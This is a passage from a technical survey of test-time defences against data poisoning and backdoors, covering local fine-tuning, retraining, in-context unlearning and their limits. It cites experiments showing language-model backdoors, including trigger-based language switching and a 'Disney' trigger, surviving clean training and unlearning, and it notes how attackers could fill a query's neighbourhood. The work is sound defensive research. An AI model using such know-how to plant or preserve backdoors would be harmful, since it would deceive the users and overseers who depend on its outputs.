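The gains are largest where the model had not seen similar text before. GPT-2's training data included web pages much like those in the Pile, but not the Pile's computer code. GPT-Neo had already trained on the whole Pile, and its error fell by only 4%. GPT-Neo is the closer comparison for a poisoning defence, because the global model has already trained on the records that the defender retrieves. One more step on them may therefore change it very little. Predictions on a few poisoned inputs could still change a lot when the average error changes little, but these experiments did not measure that.

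Hardt and Sun also checked whether the gain came from using the test text itself to find the neighbours. When they used the first half of each text for the search and scored only the second half, the error for the smallest model was 83% of the original instead of 82%. Training on the neighbours worked much better than adding them to the model's context. For GPT-2 Large, training reduced the error from 1.07 to 0.85 bits per byte, while adding the neighbours to the context reduced it only to 1.06. But GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved text, which put the context method at a disadvantage.

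### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Together with the number of steps, it determines how far the model moves from its poisoned starting point. Consider a model with a single adjustable number θ, the predicted rating of one video. Fake ratings have pushed θ to 5, while all 50 retrieved users rated the video 2. Each training step on one record with rating *y* changes θ to

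θ − η(θ − *y*),

where η is the learning rate. After *T* steps, θ = 2 + 3(1 − η)ᵀ.

| Learning rate η | One pass (50 steps) | Five passes (250 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the model is undertuned and still recommends the video after the defender has finished retrieval and training. At 0.01, five passes almost remove the poisoning's effect, but one pass does not.

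Larger steps are not always better, because some of the retrieved records may be false. In a single pass over *k* records with step size η, the record in position *j* has a weight of η(1 − η)ᵏ⁻ʲ in the final value. With η = 0.1 and *k* = 50, the last record has a weight of 0.1 and the first only about 0.0006. With η = 0.01, the weights are 0.01 and about 0.006, so the order matters much less.

In this simple model, training on the nearest record first would help against a false copy of the target, because later genuine records would largely overwrite its effect. But Hardt and Sun suggest that in a large network the first step matters most, since it is the largest and determines where the later ones begin. If so, a false copy used first would have the most influence. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order of training matters under attack.

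The other danger is overfitting, where the model learns the peculiarities of *k* records instead of what they have in common. Even the average of a few records is unreliable. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 12 ratings typically differs from the true average by about 0.29, and the average of 50 by about 0.14. A network with millions of weights can do worse, because it can fit every record exactly, including the false ones.

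In one baseline for their language experiments, Hardt and Sun trained the model repeatedly on the first half of a test text before it predicted the second half. They allowed up to 50 steps, but the model began to overfit after seven. Fifty steps on 50 different neighbours are less risky because the neighbours provide more variety than one text. Five passes over the same 50 neighbours are riskier than one, and the usual remedy is to stop early.

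Hardt and Sun used each model's default settings instead of tuning them, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for the GPT-2 models and 0.000005 for GPT-Neo. A defender who wants to tune the settings can treat some training records as queries, hide their labels, fine-tune on their neighbours and measure the error.

The global model already predicts most ordinary records well, so the settings with the lowest average error will tend to be those that change it only slightly. Such small changes may leave a targeted attack in place. To correct for this, the defender could plant known poison in a copy of the training set and choose settings that also remove its effect. How well this works would depend on how closely the planted poison resembled the real attack.

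### Which layers to update

Updating only the last layer takes little compute and limits overfitting. A last layer that maps 512 features to ten classes has 5,130 parameters, while the layers before it may have millions. The defender can also compute every training record's features in advance and run only the last layer on them at prediction time.

The drawback of updating only the last layer is that the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the poison. In the earlier example, a backdoor made the network represent a cat with a yellow square as though it were a ship. A new last layer receives only that representation, which lacks the information needed to identify the cat. Updating only the last layer is more promising when poisoning has shifted the boundary between classes but left the representation mostly intact.

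Hardt and Sun updated the entire network, which was practical because each neighbour needed only one training step. Doing this could also correct the earlier layers, but only if the retrieved records produce gradients that oppose the planted behaviour. Clean records without the trigger may barely activate the weights responsible for a backdoor. In that case, training on them would leave the backdoor largely unchanged, however many layers the defender updated.

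### Resetting the weights

Without the reset after each prediction, an attacker who had planted false ratings could steer the model just by repeatedly requesting recommendations for an account with similar ratings. Each request would retrieve the false ratings and train the shared model on them again, so their effect on other users' recommendations would grow.

Carry-over also makes predictions depend on the order in which users arrive. The same user could get different recommendations because of who came before, and an investigator could not reproduce a wrong prediction without replaying all earlier queries.

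The defender has to reset the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, as well as the weights. Adam, which Hardt and Sun used, keeps two running averages for every weight. If the defender restores the weights but not these averages, the previous query's neighbours still affect the next update.

A service that handles several queries at once also needs a separate working copy of the weights for each. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters stored at four bytes each, one copy takes 5.2 gigabytes. The gradients and Adam's two averages bring the total to about 21 gigabytes per query, not counting the memory for the text. Updating only the last layer avoids most of this memory use.

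### The cost of each query

An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass. A training step also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes roughly twice as much computation, so each step is equivalent to about three forward passes. Training on 50 records, one at a time, for five epochs takes 250 steps, equivalent to about 750 forward passes. If one forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, the query takes about 3.75 seconds plus retrieval time. Processing records in batches can reduce the wait but not the total computation.

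One pass over 50 neighbours takes about as much compute as 150 forward passes, and a pass over 20 takes about as much as 60. Long documents take more compute because each chunk needs its own step. Hardt and Sun note that the defender can stop at any point and keep most of the gain in accuracy, since the first few steps help most. But reversing a planted prediction may take many more steps, as the one-number example shows.

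RVD's measured delays were fairly short. On Yelp, Xu and colleagues report these average times per user:

| Model | Ordinary prediction | With RVD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 0.007 s | 0.056 s | 8 times |
| AutoRec | 0.007 s | 0.131 s | 19 times |
| CDAE | 0.162 s | 1.268 s | 8 times |
| NSVD | 0.169 s | 0.595 s | 4 times |

They call the delay negligible for one user, which is reasonable for a tenth of a second but less so for CDAE's longer delay. The delays also add up for the operator. Serving all 14,575 Yelp users one after another with CDAE would take about five hours instead of 40 minutes.

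Xu and colleagues suggest storing each user's neighbours and updating the list only periodically, which would save most of the search time. They also propose sending small models and the neighbours' ratings to the user's device for fine-tuning. This would reduce the server's work but also give each user other people's ratings, a serious privacy problem for many services.

The computation for per-query training quickly adds up compared with training once. Training a global model on 10,000 records for five passes takes 50,000 single-record steps, and local fine-tuning at 250 steps per query reaches that total after 200 queries. A defender with many queries could use the same computation for a good deal of filtering and retraining, so local fine-tuning makes most sense when queries are few or individual predictions are important.

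### Repairing the model once with test inputs

A defender can avoid the extra computation on each query by repairing the model permanently. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) proposes a method for someone who has a backdoored image classifier but not its training data. It uses a batch of 100 unlabelled test images, some of which contain the attacker's trigger. The repair relies on these triggered images, whereas RVD doesn't require any.

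The method first looks for images in the batch that contain the trigger. For each image, it temporarily removes neurons that the image activates strongly and that contribute little to the batch as a whole, then counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image contains the trigger, removing these neurons tends to disable the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images change too. The method treats the six images with the highest counts as poisoned.

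It then estimates each neuron's contribution to the backdoor with a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For neuron *j*, this is

φⱼ = E[*V*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *V*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of neurons still present when the method removes neurons in a random order and reaches *j*, and *V* is the attack success rate. The average E runs over random orders, of which the experiments used 40. A second calculation uses accuracy for *V*, with the model's original predictions standing in for the missing labels. The method permanently removes neurons that contribute a lot to the attack and little to accuracy.

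Guan and colleagues tested the defence against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with triggers in 10% of the test batch. On one common network, average attack success fell from 88% to 2%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, attack success fell from 99% to 2% and accuracy from 54% to 50%. When only 1% of the incoming images were poisoned, the defender had to combine 20 batches and two detectors. Attack success on CIFAR-10 then fell to 6%, and accuracy to 85%.

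These results depend on detection. When the method used randomly chosen images instead of the detected ones, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. TeCo, an alternative detector that compares how predictions change under different image corruptions, worked well on the first network but not on VGG19, where 66% of attacks still succeeded after the repair.

Guan and colleagues removed neurons instead of fine-tuning on the images that seemed clean. They argue that detection is imperfect and that even a very small share of poisoned samples can preserve the backdoor during fine-tuning. This problem could also affect local fine-tuning, where the defender also trains on records that may include some poison. Their argument does not apply exactly, because their defender has no true labels and would have to train on the backdoored model's own predictions. In RVD, genuine neighbours come with genuine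 ratings.

A permanent repair adds no computation to later queries, but any loss of accuracy is also permanent. The method also depends on images with triggers appearing in the test stream. If an attacker has poisoned the model to misclassify one specific photograph without a trigger, there may be no group of suspicious test images to find.

### Later work on test-time defences

RVD seems to have no published replication by another group and no direct successor. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey published nine months after RVD, divides defences into filtering the data and making the trained model more robust, with no category for changes at prediction time. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) has such a category, but describes it as detecting or suppressing triggered behaviour, for example by removing outliers or testing how stable a prediction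 is when the input is blurred.

Several newer test-time defences leave the suspect model's weights unchanged. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) checks the suspect model's predictions with a separate vision-language model, such as CLIP. A backdoor in the suspect model cannot corrupt the checker, but the checker could have its own backdoor. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* addresses that possibility. It reports that poisoned images match the attacker's caption closely but not other captions with the same meaning, and uses this difference to detect them.

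Of these defences, the most similar to local fine-tuning is for language models that the defender can reach only through a web service. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues retrieve examples relevant to the task and add them to the model's input. The examples come from a pool of clean data, so the attacker cannot place false records among them. A defender with a clean pool and access to the model's weights could fine-tune on the retrieved examples instead, which is close to what Hardt and Sun proposed but did not test.

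## Retraining a separate model on the similar records

Local retraining has no poisoned starting weights to correct, because the defender trains a fresh model for each query. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, study this procedure for predicting numbers. They define the model for a query *x* as

*g*ₓ = arg min over *f* of (1/*k*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²,

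where *f* ranges over networks of a fixed design and the sum covers only the *k* records in *N*(*x*). A record outside the neighbourhood doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no influence through the fitted weights, however extreme its label. This is the main security argument for retraining. The experiments behind the method mostly measure accuracy on data that nobody has poisoned.

### From local learning to SVM-KNN

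In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) applied the idea to handwritten digits. They chose each digit's neighbours by comparing pixels, then retrained only the last layer of a network that had already learned from the whole training set. According to Hardt and Sun, retraining every layer for each digit would have been too slow. Bottou recalls that the algorithm was slow but reached an error rate of 3.3% on a standard set of digits, better than all previous systems. Three months later, Patrice Simard reached 2.5% with a different measure of distance between images, so the choice of distance may have mattered as much as the local training.

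Later papers describe Bottou and Vapnik's system differently. *Can Boosting with SVM as Week Learners Help?* (2016) describes a network trained on only the nearby examples, while *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) describes fine-tuning the last layer of a pre-trained network. The difference matters for a defence because distant records have no influence on a network trained only on nearby examples, but in the system Bottou and Vapnik built, distant records had influenced every layer except the last.

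*SVM-KNN* (Zhang, Berg and colleagues, 2006) uses a support vector machine (SVM) as its local model, without a pre-trained network. An SVM is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes. According to *Can Boosting with SVM as Week Learners Help?*, the algorithm finds the *k* records nearest to the query and, if they all have the same label, returns that label. Otherwise it computes the distances between the neighbours, uses those distances to train an SVM and classifies the query. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, SVM-KNN classified 59% of images correctly with 15 training images per class and 66% with 30.

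The early exit would help an attacker who can fill the neighbourhood. With the 30 false records from the earlier example and *k* = 30, the algorithm would return the attacker's label without training anything. A faster version of SVM-KNN may make this harder. It selects candidates with a distance that is quick to compute, then picks the *k* nearest of them with a slower one. If the quick distance compares pixels and the slower one uses an encoder, the first search might leave out images poisoned by feature collision, because they still look like another class. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

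Other local methods train one model per region instead of one per query. *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs* (2021) describes splitting the input space into regions and fitting an SVM in each. The computation for an SVM grows faster than the number of records, so fitting many small SVMs takes less computation than fitting one large one. Powers, Hastie and Tibshirani similarly fit a separate linear model to each cluster. A defender could train such models before any query arrives, but an attacker would then only need to place false records somewhere in the target's region, rather than right beside the target.

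### A line through the origin

A model with one adjustable number shows how much depends on the poison's position. Suppose the clean records (*x*, *y*) are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the model is *y* = *ax*. Least squares gives

*a* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = 14/14 = 1,

so the prediction for a query at 2.1 is 2.1.

Suppose an attacker adds the record (10, 0). The top of the fraction stays at 14, the bottom rises to 114, and the global prediction falls to 2.1 × 14/114 = 0.26. The three records nearest to the query are still the clean ones, so a model retrained on them predicts 2.1. If the attacker adds (10, −1000) instead, the global prediction falls to about −184, while the local prediction stays at 2.1.

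Suppose the attacker instead puts the false record at (2, 0). The global fit uses all four records and gives *a* = 14/18, so it predicts 1.63. The three nearest records are now (2, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 3), which give *a* = 13/17 and a prediction of 1.61. Fitting only the nearest records no longer helps, and reducing *k* to 2 worsens the prediction to 1.05.

The next table adds local fine-tuning, which starts from the global value of *a* and takes gradient steps on half the average squared error over the three nearest records, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the last row, an attacker has placed three false records exactly at the query.

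| False records | Global model | Fine-tuned, 1 step | Fine-tuned, 5 steps | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at (10, 0) | 0.26 | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.10 |
| One at (2, 0) | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Three at (2.1, 0) | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Retraining does best against the distant poisoned record and worst against the three poisoned records at the query. The fine-tuned model's prediction is always between those of the global and retrained models, and more steps bring it closer to the retrained model's. In the middle row, all the methods give nearly the same prediction, but all are wrong by about 0.5, so a defender can't take similar predictions as a sign that the data are clean.

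### How distant records can still have an influence

The formula for *g*ₓ removes a distant record's influence only if nothing else in the procedure depends on that record, and retrieval often does. Training the encoder on poisoned data can change which neighbours the search returns, and so can an ordinary preprocessing step. Suppose a table has two columns, each with a range of 10, and the defender divides each column by its range. A record that differs from the query by 1 in the first column is nearer than one that differs by 2 in the second. If the attacker adds a record that stretches the second column's range to 100, the scaled distances become 0.1 and 0.02, and the order reverses. The added record can have this effect even if it is far from the query and never enters its neighbourhood.

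Poisoning can still affect predictions through frozen layers, which the defender does not retrain, even when retrieval works perfectly. Bottou and Vapnik's system would have had this weakness, although poisoned records could not have distorted its raw-pixel distances. In the line example, suppose a frozen layer passes ordinary values of *x* through unchanged but has a backdoor that makes it output 0.5 whenever the input carries a trigger. The defender searches by the original values, retrieves the three clean records and correctly fits *a* = 1. For a query at 2.1 with the trigger, the model still predicts 0.5.

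Poisoned records anywhere in the training set can also affect a prediction through the choice of *k*. *Completely Lazy Learning* (Garcia, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) points out that local classifiers are called lazy because they train nothing until a query arrives, yet their users generally choose *k* by cross-validation on the training data. They hide some records, predict them with various values of *k*, and keep the value with the lowest error. In the example with (10, 0), changing *k* from 3 to 4 would bring the false record into the fit and move the prediction from 2.1 to 0.26.

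A defender can close these routes by fixing the scaling and *k* in advance and using an encoder trained on clean outside data. Choosing *k* with a small set of verified records would also work. Any other setting the defender would normally tune on the whole training set, such as the learning rate or the number of passes, also needs to be fixed in advance or chosen with verified records.

### Fewer distant poisons but fewer records

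Retraining on a small neighbourhood excludes most of the distant poison but leaves the model little data to learn from. Banerjee and Sarkar illustrate this trade-off with 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and flattens out further away. One network trained on all the points smoothed the oscillations away. Small networks trained on the five nearest points followed the oscillations, but their predictions were visibly noisy where the curve was smooth. Networks trained on 20 neighbours predicted the smooth part well but missed the oscillations. Over 50 repetitions, the median squared error was 0.003 with five neighbours, the best local version, and 0.023 for the network trained on all the points.

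This is a large gain, but each local network had 16 parameters (one hidden layer of five units) and only five training records, so it could often fit a false label exactly.

In the classical analysis of nearest neighbours, which Banerjee and Sarkar extend to networks, the error has two parts. The variance, which comes from noise in the labels, is σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The bias comes from using records that differ from the query, and grows with the radius of the neighbourhood, roughly (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*) for *n* records that vary in *d* independent directions. If the function changes at most in proportion to distance, and all constants are set to 1, the expected squared error is about

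1/*k* + (*k*/*n*)^(2/*d*).

With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 2, the best *k* is 100 and the error is 0.020. Keeping 100 false records in the minority requires at least 201 neighbours, which raises the error by about a quarter, to 0.025. With *d* = 10, the best *k* is about 18, and using 201 raises the error by 37%, from 0.34 to 0.46. The constants will differ in any real problem, but the calculation suggests that a defender can sometimes use a much larger neighbourhood than the one that gives the lowest error, without losing much accuracy. A minority of false records can still move a least-squares fit, as the point at (2, 0) did.

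Banerjee and Sarkar choose *k* separately for each query. Their approach builds on an older rule that tries several neighbourhood sizes and accepts the largest one whose prediction is statistically indistinguishable from those of all smaller sizes. They prove that the error shrinks nearly as fast as any method could achieve without knowing how smooth the function is. The rule would limit the influence of distant records on *k*, since it compares only predictions around the query. But a tight cluster of false records would probably defeat it. Predictions from small and large neighbourhoods would then differ, much as they do where a function really changes quickly, and the rule would keep *k* small. The proofs assume that all records come from the same distribution, which excludes an attacker.

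### When to retrain instead of fine-tuning

Retraining is the better choice when the defender distrusts the global model, expects most of the poison to lie away from the query, and can make good predictions with a simple model. Simple models often work well on tables of numbers, and on images when a clean outside encoder already separates the classes. With retraining, the defender also doesn't have to work out how many steps it takes to overcome a poisoned starting point, but still has to train the new model properly.

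Fine-tuning is often the only practical choice for harder tasks. Fifty documents are too few to train a network to write English from scratch, so Hardt and Sun's method has to start with a pre-trained language model. Fine-tuning may also do less damage when false records dominate the neighbourhood, because a few steps preserve some of what the model learned from genuine records elsewhere. The last row of the table shows this benefit, but the first row shows that a few steps also leave the effect of distant poison in place.

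A defender can sometimes combine the advantages of fine-tuning and retraining by taking a model that someone else trained on clean data and fine-tuning it on the similar records. The starting weights then contain useful knowledge but have not been exposed to the poisoned set. For this defence, the approach counts as retraining because the only suspect records the model is trained on are those retrieved as similar.

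### Models that take labelled records as context

TabPFN and TabICL, the tabular networks that copies of a target row can mislead, can approximate a separate model trained on the similar records without any local training. A defender could supply only those records as context. The attacker's rows cannot have affected the networks' weights, which come from earlier training on mostly synthetic tables.

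Both networks can also handle only a limited number of rows. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) could use no more than about 10,000 with either, and had to sample from its larger datasets. Retrieving neighbours would be a natural alternative to random sampling.

The evidence on security is less encouraging. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which changing a single context example made a simple one-layer network produce whatever prediction the attacker wanted. That attack did not transfer readily to larger networks, but other attacks on larger networks succeeded. They also cite work by Yu and others, in which retrieving examples helped language models against altered queries but could make them more vulnerable to altered examples. This finding is closer to the poisoning problem than most of the evidence on local learning, and it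 suggests that retrieval alone may make models more vulnerable to poisoning.

Switching to a context model can also increase vulnerability to altered queries, a separate problem from poisoning. Djilani and colleagues altered queries from a credit-scoring dataset while leaving the context clean. Accuracy on the altered queries was 8.5% for TabPFN and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust of the specialised models. Replacing context rows with altered ones that kept their correct labels raised accuracy considerably, in one case from 9.9% to 41.2%.

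### Exact unlearning by in-context learning

A record that never affected a model's weights doesn't have to be removed from them. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, use this fact to unlearn training examples from a language model adapted to a particular task. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they put a few labelled examples in its prompt. To unlearn a record exactly, they choose those examples as if the record had never been available.

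Removing a record is easy when the prompt's examples are drawn at random. If the record is in the prompt, the defender draws a replacement, and otherwise does nothing. Removal is harder when the examples are selected more carefully, because a record can affect the selection without being chosen. ERASE turns the records into vectors, groups them into clusters and uses the record nearest each cluster's centre as an example. Removing any record could shift a centre and change which record is nearest, so ERASE rounds the centres to a grid, and removing one record then rarely changes them. When it does, ERASE repeats the clustering. The expected amount of computation per removal does not grow with the size of the model or the dataset.

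Muresanu and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model, and partly retraining it after each removal. On a task about sports, each removal took about 71 trillion arithmetic operations with fine-tuning and practically none with in-context learning. But a prompt with two examples raised the computation for each query from 7.0 billion operations to 20.7 billion. The extra 13.7 billion operations per query cancel the saving after about 5,200 queries per removal. With four examples, the saving is gone after 2,600 queries.

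Longer examples reduce the advantage. For a dialogue task, the published figures imply a break-even point of about 440 queries, though the paper's table gives 40, which is probably a misprint. Handling many removals together also favours fine-tuning, because one retraining run can cover them all. Accuracy was similar to fine-tuning's on several of the 15 tasks, but the difference varied widely between tasks.

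Deletion is just as exact with local retraining if *k*, the scaling and the encoder do not depend on the training set. After the defender deletes the named record, the next search returns another record in its place. Every later prediction is then what it would have been if the record had never existed, and there is no stored local model to repair. If the encoder was trained on the full set, deletion is exact only if the defender retrains the encoder too. Similarly, ERASE cannot remove anything the language model learned in its original training.

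*In-Context Unlearning* (2023) has a similar name but describes an approximate method. The method gives a trained model the unwanted records with changed labels to try to counteract their influence on its answers. The model's weights still contain whatever it learned from those records.

Both methods require someone to identify the unwanted records, which a defender facing unknown poison cannot do. If 1% of the available examples are false, a random choice of four includes at least one false example about 4% of the time, and it then affects every query because they all use the same prompt. An attacker who knows how ERASE works might raise that chance by placing a false example near the centre of a cluster.

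## Does fine-tuning on similar records unlearn the poison?

The argument for local fine-tuning as unlearning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to gradually forget records it learned earlier as it trains on others. Most records in a neighbourhood are genuine, so training on them does not refresh the poison. Fine-tuning should therefore remove the poison's influence at the query, where it matters.

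RVD's lower hit ratios are consistent with this argument, but they do not show how close the fine-tuned model is to one trained without the fake users. A simple calculation and experiments on other forms of unlearning provide better evidence.

### How much of the poisoning gradient steps remove

Suppose that the local loss, meaning the average error on the neighbourhood, is quadratic, as it is in linear regression. If its lowest point is *w*\*, the gradient at any weights *w* is *H*(*w* − *w*\*). The curvature matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. A gradient step of size *s* then gives

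*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*\* = (*I* − *sH*)(*w*ₜ − *w*\*),

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Now take the same steps from two starting points, a global model trained on clean data and a poisoned one whose weights differ from it by *d*. The lowest point *w*\* is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. After *T* steps, the two models differ by

(*I* − *sH*)ᵀ*d*,

where the exponent *T* is the number of steps. In a direction with curvature *h*, the share of the shift that remains is (1 − *sh*)ᵀ. The table uses *s* = 0.1.

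| Curvature | After 20 steps | After 250 steps | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger steps help only up to a point, because training diverges if *s* exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 1, a step size of 1 removes the shift in the direction of largest curvature in one step, but leaves 82% of the shift in a direction of curvature 0.01 after 20 steps.

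When a linear model's loss is half the average squared error, the curvature of the loss in a direction is the average squared value of the neighbours' features along that direction. The curvature is 0.01 if half the neighbours have the value 0.1 and half have −0.1, and 0 if they all have the value 0. Fifty neighbours can span at most 50 directions, so fine-tuning on them leaves the weights of a linear output with 512 input features unchanged in at least 462 directions.

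The first step of the argument is therefore only partly right. Training on the neighbours overwrites what they carry information about and leaves everything else in place, whether it came from poison or from genuine records. A defender could add a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, which gives the loss the same extra curvature in all directions. After 20 steps, a penalty with curvature 1 would leave only 12% of the poisoning in the flat directions, but also only 12% of the genuine knowledge there.

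In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the formula is at best an approximation for small changes in the weights. The Adam optimiser also scales each weight's step separately, so it can move the weights in directions that plain gradient descent would not, though not necessarily towards the clean model.

### Why the query may still be safe

Poison left in the flat directions may not affect the one prediction the defender needs to get right. In a linear model, a shift in the weights changes the prediction only through its dot product with the query's features. If those features are a linear combination of the neighbours' features, a shift in a direction that is flat for all the neighbours does not change the prediction.

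In this example, a model has two features. The first describes ordinary content, and the second is 1 if the input carries a trigger. All the neighbours have the features (1, 0), and poisoning has raised both weights by 3. The next table shows how far the poisoning moves the prediction, again with *s* = 0.1.

| Query | Before fine-tuning | After 20 steps | After 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no trigger | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
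| (1, 0.1), slightly outside the span | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1), with trigger | 6.0 | 3.36 | 3.00 |

Fine-tuning protects the first query almost completely and the second fairly well, even though the second weight never changes. Retrieval makes this outcome more likely because records similar to the query tend to have similar features. But even when the query lies in the span of its neighbours' features, fine-tuning removes the poison slowly if the neighbours barely vary in some direction that matters for the query, because the loss has little curvature in that direction.

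The third row shows why backdoors are harder to remove. If the trigger doesn't affect the encoder's output, the search returns clean neighbours that lack the trigger, and training on them doesn't change the trigger's weight. If the trigger does affect the output, the search tends to return the attacker's records, which carry false labels. The backdoor probably survives in both cases, unless the training set includes genuine records with the same pattern.

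### When the neighbourhood contains poison

The calculation so far assumed clean neighbours. Poison in the neighbourhood moves the point to which training converges, and extra steps cannot correct that.

In the earlier example, fake users pushed one video's predicted rating from 2 to 5. Fine-tuning on 50 genuine neighbours eventually brings it back to 2. If five of the 50 neighbours are instead fake users who rated the video 5, the prediction converges to 2.3. If 30 are fake, it converges to 3.8.

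So part of the error comes from the poisoned starting point and shrinks with more training steps, while the rest comes from poison in the neighbourhood and grows towards its full size. This weakens the second step of the argument. If a "mostly clean" neighbourhood is 90% genuine, the other 10% still shifts a least-squares prediction by a tenth of the difference between the false and true ratings. Classification is less sensitive, since a small shift may not change which class comes first.

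### How long a backdoor survives clean training

Souly and colleagues measured how much a model forgets an attack when all the later training data are clean. They took a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

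The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training, although every mixture had produced a nearly perfect attack. With one mixture, the rate dropped faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The experiment covered only three mixtures, so a defender can't use it to work out which backdoors last longest.

This is far more training than a local defence would do, since each of those steps used a whole batch of text, while a local defence might take 250 steps on single records. However, the clean text was a broad sample, and records that resemble the query might overwrite the behaviour faster if they carry any information about the trigger.

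In the same study, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a random mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more. A few false records may therefore do harm even when genuine ones outnumber them.

In a related test, planting the backdoor took more poisoned examples in total when they were densely packed into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison, and a dense batch uses many of the examples in one step. If this is right, training on neighbours one at a time could help the attacker, because each false record gets its own step. Their explanation is only a hypothesis, and the test was on pretraining.

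### Unlearning when the defender knows all the poison

Unlearning should be much easier for a defender who knows which records are false. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, giving each the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews.

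The method closest to local fine-tuning continues training on the remaining clean records. Two variants change only the last three layers. One trains them further, and the other retrains them from scratch. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an indiscriminate attack and ten passes over the clean images. Retraining the whole network without the poison gave 89.2%.

| Poisoned images | Before unlearning | All layers trained further | Last layers trained further | Last layers retrained |
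|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 72.7% | 50.7% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 63.8% | 43.3% |

Training all the layers repaired most of the damage. Updating only the last layers made accuracy worse than doing nothing, even though every record used for the update was clean. Local defences that freeze the earlier layers to save computation could also reduce accuracy. The attack was unusually strong, because the attacker could alter the poisoned images without limit.

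The results were different for targeted attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues used gradient matching to make the network misclassify particular images, with 750 poisoned records, or 1.5% of the training set. The attack worked on only about 30% of the chosen targets, so unlearning could be tested only on those. Continued training on clean images kept test accuracy high but did little or nothing to correct the predictions on the targets. None of the eight methods fully removed the poisoning, and none fully removed a backdoor in GPT-2 triggered by the word "Disney".

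Reversing the gradient on the poisoned images worked somewhat better for the image network, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. It also requires a list of the poisoned records, which a local defence doesn't have.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also looked for traces of poison that do not affect predictions. They added random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and measured how strongly the trained model's gradients lined up with it. A model trained without the noise would score about 0 on average. In one test, the score was 0.35 before unlearning and 0.23 after fine-tuning with added noise. Most of the methods had appeared to work well on a standard test, which uses the model's error on a record to guess whether the record was in the training set. A defender who relied on that test alone could wrongly conclude that the poison was gone.

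Smaller experiments with linear and logistic regression provided two explanations. Removing poison required a larger change in the weights than removing random clean records, so a method with limited computation may stop too early. The required change was also nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the clean records, as the quadratic calculation predicts when poisoning shifts the weights in directions where clean data have little or no curvature.

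These results apply only partly to local fine-tuning. Ten passes over 49,250 clean images amount to almost 500,000 single-image gradients, about 2,000 times as many as 250 local steps. The defender also knew every false record. Both differences make local defence harder. But the clean images came from the whole training set, so few would have been similar to the target. Training only on the target's neighbours concentrates the changes where they affect its prediction. A useful experiment would be to run the same gradient-matching attack, fine-tune on each target's neighbours, and count how many predictions recover.

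*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, likewise assumes that the defender has identified the poison. Its tests include 2,500 and 5,000 flipped labels and a backdoor, all on CIFAR-10. One method, PGU, failed to maintain test accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose to 5,000. ℓ₁-sparsity, which adds a penalty that drives weights towards zero, best balanced accuracy and forgetting. This is consistent with the idea that a penalty can move weights in directions where the loss on clean data is flat, but the benchmark did not test that explanation. Success varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

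### Unlearning when some of the poison is unknown

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied a defender who has found only some of the false records. They added a small white pattern to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled all 500 as one class. They then deleted the share of these images that the defender was assumed to have found, from 10% to 100%, and retrained the network from scratch.

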